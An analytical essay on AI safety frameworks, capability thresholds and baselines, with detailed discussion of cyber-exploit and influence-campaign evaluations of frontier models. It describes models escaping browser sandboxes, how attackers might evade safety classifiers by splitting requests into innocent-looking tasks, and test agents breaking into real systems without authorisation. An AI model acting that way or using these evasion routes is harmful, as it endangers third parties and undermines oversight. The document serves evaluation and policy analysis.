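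In both cases, the number of break-ins is the smaller of the two capacities. By contrast, when a single attempt has to clear several independent hurdles, its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. An attack with chances of 5%, 50% and 2% at three hurdles succeeds 1 time in 2,000. Raising the 5% to 50% makes it succeed 1 time in 200. The overall chance rises tenfold even though the 2% hurdle is still there, but it is still small. Whether 1 in 200 is tolerable depends on how many people will try and what happens if one of them succeeds.

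A model may also save time without making anything new possible. Anthropic thinks Opus 4.8 may save even experts substantial time on work relevant to chemical and biological weapons. How much sooner a project finishes depends on how much of the work the model speeds up. If a project takes 100 weeks and the model does 10 weeks of the work ten times as fast, the project still takes 91 weeks. If the model speeds up 80 weeks of the work by the same factor, the project takes 28 weeks.

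A developer who knows only that one ability has improved tenfold can't tell which of these cases applies. The developer needs to understand the whole process, including who is attempting it and what they lack. A bottleneck also provides less protection if the same AI model can help overcome it. For example, the gang that was short of people might use the model to carry out the break-ins.

### Five absolute yardsticks

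*Expert baselines* compare a model with people who are good at the task. In the RNA test, Anthropic treated a result as notable if the model's average beat 75% of the human participants, and set a second threshold at the best participant's score. Opus 4.8 scored above the 90th percentile at predicting how sequences would perform, but below the 75th at designing new ones. Anthropic calls the test an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient" for the ability to design novel biological sequences.

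A model can beat experts on a test and still not be a substitute for them. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on the virology questions, over two and a half times the experts' average. Anthropic still judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, because it had weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. Comparing a model with experts is most informative when the test measures the skill that attackers lack.

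*Length of task in human time* has a natural unit, which most test scores lack. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. But a model that succeeds half the time may be useless for an attack that allows only one try, and two four-hour tasks may differ greatly in the harm they can do.

Measuring *completion of a whole attack* covers more of the attack chain. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan an operation and carry it through, so a model can't score well by excelling at only one stage. How much the result shows about real attacks still depends on how closely the test resembles a real network, especially whether anyone is defending it.

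*Uplift trials* come closest to measuring what a model changes, and they can show whether it removes the obstacle that was stopping people. But the trials are slow and expensive, and their participants are volunteers who don't intend to hurt anyone. The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use, since a model may provide a lot of uplift over a search engine but hardly any over last year's model.

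*Harm thresholds* specify the outcome to avoid. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The public cares most about this kind of threshold, but it is the hardest to connect to a test. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that a company should state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and then tie each measurable warning sign to a required level of protection. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it will accept. Many of the thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that anyone could check.

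### The companies' thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The table lists them alongside thresholds from OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

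| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Functionally substitute for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-resourced team can go from design to deployment without one of a small number of world-leading specialists | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
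| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Give novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | None |
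| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Develop working zero-day exploits across severity levels in multiple hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | None |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | "Additional" harm, with no date |
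| Google, harmful manipulation level 1 | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with additional expected harm at severe scale as a reasonable result | "Additional" harm, with no date |

Footnotes in Anthropic's policy explain the terms of its novel-weapons threshold. The weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds. The definition covers every step from designing an agent to spreading it, so a model that is brilliant at design but can't help with the other steps would not meet it.

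Even an absolute threshold can change. Until 26 May, two days before Anthropic released Opus 4.8, a model met the policy's threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors get weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording lowers the required damage to the level of COVID-19, but sets a higher bar for the model's capability, since it must now be able to stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and believes its earlier arguments for why models fell short would still work. That may be right, but a reader comparing a card from April with one from June should know that the threshold's wording changed.

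The definition of OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to describing an attack. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, an agency report from August 2026, gives both parts of the definition. Under the framework's own text, a model needs to meet only one of them. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold, its *Path to Astra* explained that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". This explanation covers the model's ability but not the other steps that lead to harm. Under the framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

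OpenAI's definitions may soon change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it.

Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets *alert thresholds*, which are results on early-warning tests that suggest a model could reach a critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the critical level. Alert thresholds are one part of an absolute standard that should depend on the speed of improvement, because the faster models improve, the further below the critical level the alert threshold must be set.

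### Anthropic has no cyber threshold

The Responsible Scaling Policy has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one covers the automation of research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons development. None covers cyber attack or persuasion. Strong hacking skills might make a model more worrying under either of the last two thresholds, but the policy doesn't specify a level of hacking ability that calls for stronger protections.

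The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that the 2024 version said cyber operations "require significant investigation". Two years later, Anthropic has cyber classifiers, a vetting programme and models that it keeps from the general public, but it hasn't published a capability level that triggers any of them. So a reader of the Opus 4.8 card can't look up how close the model's cyber skills are to such a level. OpenAI's cyber levels are loosely worded, but someone can at least use them to argue that a model has been misclassified.

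A threshold in the policy would not have been enough to establish whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed one. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, and acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Whether a model can "significantly help" someone depends on what the help is compared with. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a *fixed baseline* in biology, but for different years and different people. OpenAI's High level covers novices and uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Those tools predate ChatGPT, so whatever help GPT-4 could add to them counts as uplift. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023, which include GPT-4, but only for its novel-weapons threshold, which covers well-resourced teams. Its threshold for people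 with basic technical backgrounds has no stated baseline, so a reader can't tell whether "significantly help" means more help than a search engine gives or more than last year's model gives.

Someone using a *moving baseline* compares each new model with whatever is available when it comes out. Suppose every release adds 20% to the risk from the models already in use. After ten releases, the risk is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times what it was at the start. This sixfold rise is visible against a fixed baseline, but someone using a moving one would see only ten increases of 20%.

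Fixed baselines also have problems. They get harder to use as they age, because evaluators have to imagine what a team of scientists would do today with only the tools of 2021. They also can't be used to distinguish between new models once all of them are far above the baseline. And they don't measure how much harm a developer would prevent by withholding a particular model. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding the new one may prevent very little, however large its uplift over 2021.

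The skill needed to meet the cyber thresholds changes over time, because what counts as a "hardened" system depends on the state of defence. If defenders use AI to fix most of the easy flaws, a model will need more skill to meet OpenAI's Critical definition in 2028 than in 2026. That is reasonable if the threshold is supposed to track danger, since the same exploits would do less damage against better defences. But a model's score could then rise without bringing it any closer to the threshold.

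One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI progress to run at double both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without them. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares a year's improvement. In the policy's example, if a normal year improves "effective scale" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) 9-fold, a year at double the rate improves it 81-fold.

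In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if the overall rate of progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them. The company reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and that a steady trend might just continue. If Anthropic instead compared progress with what it would have been without AI tools, this case would cross the threshold. So whether the threshold is crossed depends on the baseline, even when everyone agrees about what the tools can do.

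### The marginal-risk argument

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for judging AI against what already exists. The paper addresses warnings that models whose weights anyone can download could help people make weapons, run scams or spread disinformation. It argues that the relevant question is how much such models add to what people could already do with other technology, such as a search engine.

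Their framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, and looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The analyst then considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When they applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse, they found that the research was insufficient to show how much risk open models added. Much of the disagreement arose because the studies had looked at different steps.

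The argument corrects a mistake. A model that recites facts about a pathogen can alarm a reader who doesn't know that the same facts are in a library. Restricting the model would hinder researchers and students without making anyone much safer. An analyst using the framework must also examine most of the steps between a model's score and any harm, including defences.

Comparing a model with what already exists works less well as a rule for approving successive releases. If "what already exists" includes the last approved model, the baseline rises with each approval and no one has to justify the total risk. The framework can address this because its second step asks for the existing risk, but a developer can easily report only the added risk and leave out the total.

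A harder problem arises when several developers reason this way. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one. If both release, each can truthfully say that withholding its own model would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker would have used the other. Each company correctly calculates that its own release adds no marginal risk, but if both release on that basis, together they make the attack possible.

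It also matters whether the developer can control the existing risk. Anthropic defines a marginal-risk analysis as an argument that a company's models add relatively little risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Weights that someone else has published pose an unavoidable risk because nobody can recall them, but a company can usually withdraw its own earlier model or tighten that model's safeguards. The small gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is therefore a weak reason to accept Opus 4.8 unless there is a separate reason to think Opus 4.7 was safe enough.

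Anthropic's rules address some of these concerns by making total risk harder to hide, though they don't limit it. In its Risk Reports, the company must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies proceeding partly by arguing that its model adds little, it must also compare its models and protections with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

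### When a rival has released a comparable model

Some companies reserve the right to relax their protections in response to competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

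In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Its current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

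Anthropic's remaining commitments are conditional. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary.

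Neither commitment applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, although pressure to cut corners would be greatest then. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. Both commitments also depend on the automated-research threshold, so a model that was dangerous only for its hacking skills would not trigger either.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but thinks the company broke promises people had relied on and made future agreements between companies harder. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy, says the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy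 a plan rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. He also thinks Anthropic should try to do at least what it says everyone should do.

Before Anthropic's revision, Stelling and colleagues warned that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could gradually weaken their standards together. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival doesn't entirely prevent this. If the rival's protections are poor, a company can relax its own considerably and still be more protective, and a third company can then cite both as precedent. An explicit limit on absolute risk would at least make the weakening visible.

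Some evidence suggests that competition hasn't removed all restraint. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay a model's public release and limit employees' use of it. He wrote that the company's classifiers for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and that the delay could be extended in January. This is an absolute test, at least in form, because it judges the protections by what the model requires. But Amodei also suggested that Anthropic would not hold back alone while competitors overtook it. He favoured new legislation that would let a federal body decide when companies must pause training, which would hold rivals to the same rule.

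## When does a large gain in cyber capability signal danger?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations. In the abstract of the model's card, Anthropic attributes this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". In the introduction, it attributes the decision mostly to the model's "powerful cybersecurity skills". These reasons differ because the size of the increase depends on how good the previous model was, while the skills would be just as worrying if the previous model had been nearly as good.

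### The gain and the level

Anthropic's technical post about Mythos Preview compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, which was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic puts Opus 4.6's success rate at developing exploits by itself near 0%. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned the flaws it had found in Firefox 147 into working exploits only twice. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits and got as far as register control 29 more times.

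Other tests also show a large gain. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in open-source programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel. With two hours for each flaw, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 and Mythos Preview exploited 157. Anthropic also tested models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that real attackers had exploited. Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. Most of its lead came from being the only model to succeed on every contract, so the dollar figure depends on very few contracts.

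The evidence about Mythos Preview's level of cyber capability does not depend on a comparison with Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. In the technical post, Anthropic adds that employees with no formal security training set the model to work overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

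Outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours. No other frontier model had done so. The early version could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. Anthropic concludes in the card that the model could carry out whole attacks by itself on at least small company networks with weak security.

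The same result can be evidence of both the gain and the level. Mythos Preview's 157 exploits on ExploitGym are evidence of a large gain because they are about ten times Opus 4.6's 15. They are also evidence of the level, because they cover 17% of the test's 898 flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the test makers' estimate that only 60–70% of those flaws let an attacker run code at all. Mythos Preview therefore exploited about a quarter of the flaws that could be exploited. If Anthropic had compared it with a different model, the factor of ten would change but this share would not.

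### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Cheng and colleagues were most concerned that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those blocks into a complete attack. Opus 4.6 could already help an attacker find flaws, but the attacker would usually still have needed an expert to exploit them. A tenfold gain in finding flaws would have mattered less to an attacker who already had more flaws than he could exploit. The gain in building exploits was alarming because few experts can build them, and the model could now do much of their work.

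The same skill helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is serious. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free usage. Because it had vetted these partners, Anthropic monitored their use with classifiers but did not block anything.

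A general release would have needed classifiers that blocked attackers, and Anthropic said it still had to make progress on these. It planned to try new classifiers on a forthcoming Opus model, which would be less dangerous if they failed.

Withholding Mythos Preview could only delay attackers' access to a model as capable. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that such models would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by the start of June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations. The delay makes people safer only to the extent that the software's owners fix the flaws and users install the fixes before attackers have a similar model.

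### Simulated attacks on a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far a model gets through a whole attack. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

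AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of the attack and finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, the next-best model, averaged 16 steps, and no earlier model had finished the attack. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

AISI later tested a newer version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so these results are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. Better evidence comes from AISI's other range, "Cooling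 Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. The newer checkpoint finished that attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

This improvement came without a new product name, so anyone who compared only named models would have missed it. Epoch AI notes that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results for the earlier version. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts that version and GPT-5.5 at around 22 steps each on "The Last Ones". The partners in Project Glasswing had the stronger version.

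Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 and no cyber catastrophe had followed. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the capability level of the earlier Mythos Preview was less dangerous than Anthropic feared. Epoch AI was writing in June, only weeks after the GPT-5.5 launch. Attackers may need longer than that to adopt a new tool, and OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped some of them.

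AISI's ranges are also easier than most real networks. The model starts with access to a network that no one is defending, and it is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In May, AISI was adding active defences to its tests.

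Other researchers have built ranges with defences. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), one AI agent attacks a company network of about 20 machines while another, given a 30-minute head start, defends it. Both agents use Opus 4.6. If a better model replaced it on both sides, the defence would improve too, so the attacker might do no better. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that frontier systems could sometimes alter their malicious code to get past the defences on a machine. Such defences make the test more realistic than one on an undefended network, though evading software on one machine is still easier than evading a security team watching the whole network.

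A carefully run system can also contain serious flaws that a model can find. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of their own research platform. They found several, including one in their cloud environment that let an attacker impersonate other users. The staff were defending the platform, so this doesn't show that a model could have broken in from outside. Even GPT-6.2 Astra failed to break into a fully protected target in Irregular's tests in November. There is therefore much better evidence that models can break into weak targets than strong ones.

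### When a low success rate is enough

A model that usually fails can still help an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the rates of full exploits in the Firefox test with safeguards off.

| Attempts | Opus 4.7 (1.2% each) | Opus 4.8 (8.8% each) | Mythos Preview (70.8% each) |
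|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 45% | 99% | over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, the models differ mainly in what an exploit costs. An attacker would need an average of 83 attempts per exploit with Opus 4.7, 11 with Opus 4.8 and 1.4 with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, an attempt cost $30 with Opus 4.7 and $204 with Mythos Preview. If the Firefox attempts cost the same, and Opus 4.8 cost as much per attempt as Opus 4.7, one exploit would cost about $2,500 with Opus 4.7, $340 with Opus 4.8 and $290 with Mythos Preview. This is only an illustration, because the prices come from a different test, but Opus 4.8 could be nearly as economical as Mythos Preview even though it fails 91% of the time and Mythos Preview fails 29% of the time.

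This works only if the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy with a browser exploit, because he can test it on his own computer. In one experiment, Anthropic checked exploits automatically by requiring them to read a random secret from a file that the browser's JavaScript should not be able to reach. The exploit also had to fail on the patched version, which showed that it relied on the right flaw. An attacker could use a similar check to discard every failed exploit without alerting anyone.

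Attacking a live network is different because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so buyers of exploits value reliability. In one ExploitBench task, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits for the same flaw depended partly on luck. An attacker might therefore make hundreds of attempts to develop an exploit and then use it only once.

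An attempt at a whole network attack also costs more than an attempt at one exploit. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a wiki page that summarises AISI's earlier results, puts the cost at about £65 per attempt with Opus 4.6. Anthropic charged Mythos Preview's partners $25 per million input tokens and more for output. At that price, using all 100 million tokens in AISI's test would cost at least $2,500 before any discounts. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, each completed attack would cost at least $8,300. A criminal gang might find that cheap if the victim could pay a large ransom, but only if the victim didn't notice the failed attempts.

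### Why repeated attempts are not independent

The 99% figure for 50 attempts is an upper estimate for many kinds of attack, because a model that fails at a task once will often fail again for the same reason. Suppose that Opus 4.8 could exploit 10% of targets, succeeding in 88% of its attempts on those, and could never exploit the rest. Its average success rate would still be 8.8%, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds would be only about 10%.

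This matters most to an attacker who wants to get into one particular organisation. A criminal who doesn't care whom he robs can try 50 different targets once each. If the targets are unrelated, his chance of at least one success is back to 99%. The same model could therefore be a serious danger to the public but a small one to any particular company.

The ExploitBench results show that failures cluster on particular flaws. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 flaws when given three ordinary attempts at each, and on 16 when given three attempts with extra prompting. If every flaw were equally hard and all the attempts were independent, it should have succeeded on about 27 flaws in at least one of the two sets. It succeeded on only 21, because it mostly succeeded on the same flaws in both sets.

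Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes in the Firefox test relied on the same two bugs, so many of those exploits would stop working at the same time once a user installed the update that fixed them. Anthropic counted four different bugs that Mythos Preview could use to run code, against one for Opus 4.6. For an attacker who wants exploits that will survive the next update, the number of usable bugs may be a better guide than the number of successes, which was 181 for Mythos Preview and 2 for Opus 4.6.

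### Reasons for discounting the gain

The Firefox test left out the browser's process sandbox, so an exploit that worked there might be harmless to an ordinary user. But Mythos Preview has also escaped real sandboxes. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a browser exploit in which the model combined four flaws to escape both the sandbox around the page and the one around the browser.

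ExploitBench also leaves one protection in place, the sandbox inside the V8 engine. Mythos Preview got past it and ran code of its choice on 21 of the 41 flaws. When Cheng and colleagues published the results in May, no other model had done this with the standard software. However, this gives an attacker control of only something like a browser tab, and the attacker would still need to escape the browser's outer sandbox to take over the computer. The objection therefore partly applies to ExploitBench too. It is stronger for Opus 4.8, which rarely got that far, than for Mythos Preview, which has completed the whole chain at least once.

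A model can do harm without finding new flaws. This answers another objection, that the tests supply the flaws. ExploitBench even gives the models the patch that fixes each flaw, which shows where the flaw is. By the time a flaw is public, the software's maker has usually fixed it, but many users take days or weeks to install the fix, and attackers can use the flaw against them in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours, which used to take weeks. That gives defenders much less time to update.

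Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, starting from crashes, wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and produced eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two. The models were not all working on the same bugs, so these counts are not a clean measure of how much better Mythos Preview was. But they do show that Opus 4.8 could sometimes turn a crash into a working exploit too.

### Could earlier models have found the same flaws?

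The most serious challenge to Anthropic's account is about finding flaws rather than exploiting them. AISLE, a security startup, claims that some small models anyone can download can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. If that is right, withholding Mythos Preview did little to keep those flaws from attackers.

Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, is a harder test. Its code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and several AI tools had reportedly scanned it before Mythos Preview did. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

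Supporters can point to the number of flaws that companies have found with the model. Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical flaws reported by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for much of the search, and a company that searches far more code will find more flaws even if its model is no better. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the change in Mozilla's results to both more capable models and much better techniques for directing them and filtering out false alarms. To isolate the new model's contribution, someone would have to give Opus 4.6 the same code, budget and techniques.

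Recognising a flaw is also easier than finding one in a large program and knowing that it matters. A tool that flags every suspicious line will catch the real flaws along with thousands of harmless lines, and someone has to check them all. Curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare reported that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because the model can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

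The evidence of a jump is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development, but that its practical advance in finding flaws is unclear. This seems right, and it means that the claim about small models doesn't undermine Anthropic's main reason for withholding Mythos Preview, which was that it could turn flaws into working exploits.

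### What safeguards change

Ordinary customers could use Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 only with safeguards on. By default, Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 4.8 block requests that are almost always harmful, such as writing a computer worm, and requests for exploits, which have some legitimate uses. They allow requests to search for flaws, which are more often legitimate. Security professionals can apply for exemptions.

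With safeguards on, both Opus models scored zero in the Firefox test. On CyberGym, Opus 4.8 reproduced 1.0% of the flaws and Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.1%, a difference of about 92 flaws. So on CyberGym, the newer and more capable Opus 4.8 was less useful than Opus 4.7 to an attacker who could not get around the classifiers.

The safeguards did not block everything. Anthropic reports that on OSS-Fuzz, Opus 4.8 found a way to write outside the allotted memory on 4.9% of targets with safeguards on and 18.1% with them off. This is a step towards an exploit, but neither Opus model got further with safeguards on. An attacker able to do the rest himself would still have got some help.

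These results show how the classifiers handle the requests in a standard test, but a real attacker would try to disguise what he was doing, perhaps by splitting an exploit into small tasks that each look innocent. Even without disguise, zero successes in 250 independent trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%, which is the rate at which Opus 4.7 produced exploits without safeguards. However, repetition is riskier for the attacker here, because Anthropic can see a customer's blocked requests and is more likely to notice someone who needs hundreds of attempts.

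A gain measured without safeguards matters most for people who don't face them or can get around them, such as a thief who has stolen the model, a dishonest employee of a vetted organisation, or a skilled user who can disguise a request. For everyone else, a change in the classifiers can matter more than a new model.

### From withholding models to restricting uses

Mythos Preview's abilities did not stay exceptional for long. In June, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8, according to scores Epoch AI collected. But a small gain over a model already too dangerous to release freely is not reassuring, and Anthropic released the model underlying Mythos 5 to the public only as Fable 5, with added safeguards.

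In July, Opus 5 produced full exploits in 52% of the Firefox trials, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 71% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Opus 5 to the public. By then the company was relying less on withholding models and more on restricting what the public could do with them. On CyScenarioBench, for example, Opus 5.5 succeeded only at the access levels for approved users.

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access, each of which includes Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, the vetted-access model from September. Anthropic moved existing Project Glasswing members to one of these levels, Specialized Access. The danger from a new gain in cyber capability now depends heavily on whether Anthropic assigns people to the right level.

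OpenAI also released a model whose abilities it considered dangerous. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, the same month it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. The rating is based on what Astra can do, regardless of how capable the previous model was.

AI agents being tested have also attacked real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a separate case, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of AISI's 122 runs of one test, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. These incidents are direct evidence that capable agents can threaten people outside a test, even when no criminal is using them.

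## When does a large gain in persuasion or influence capability signal danger?

An attacker can check on his own computer whether an exploit works, but someone trying to change people's minds has no such check. An argument that persuades one reader may not persuade another, and its author may never find out. To change many minds, he also has to reach people, keep his accounts open and seem genuine.

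Researchers measure persuasion and the ability to run influence campaigns separately. In a persuasion experiment, real people rate their opinions before and after talking to a model. This measures how far their opinions move, but the researchers supply the audience and pay it. In a campaign test, a model runs fake accounts on a simulated social media platform, where no real person reads the posts. A grader checks whether the model did what a competent operator would do to reach an audience.

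### Anthropic's campaign test

According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary, Anthropic introduced its campaign test in the Mythos Preview card. The version it used for Opus 4.8 had two scenarios. In the voter suppression scenario, the model had to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate through astroturfing, passing off an organised campaign as the spontaneous views of ordinary people. In the domestic polarisation scenario, it had to identify divisions between groups in a country and deepen them with emotional messages tailored to each group.

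The simulated platform put up obstacles, such as suspending accounts. Anthropic ran each scenario three times at each of three levels of obstruction. It scored the model against 70 criteria, including whether it posted at realistic times for the account's supposed location and changed the content in response to engagement data. All the models were helpful-only versions.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
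|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 73.3% (about 51 of 70 criteria) | 55.1% (about 39) |
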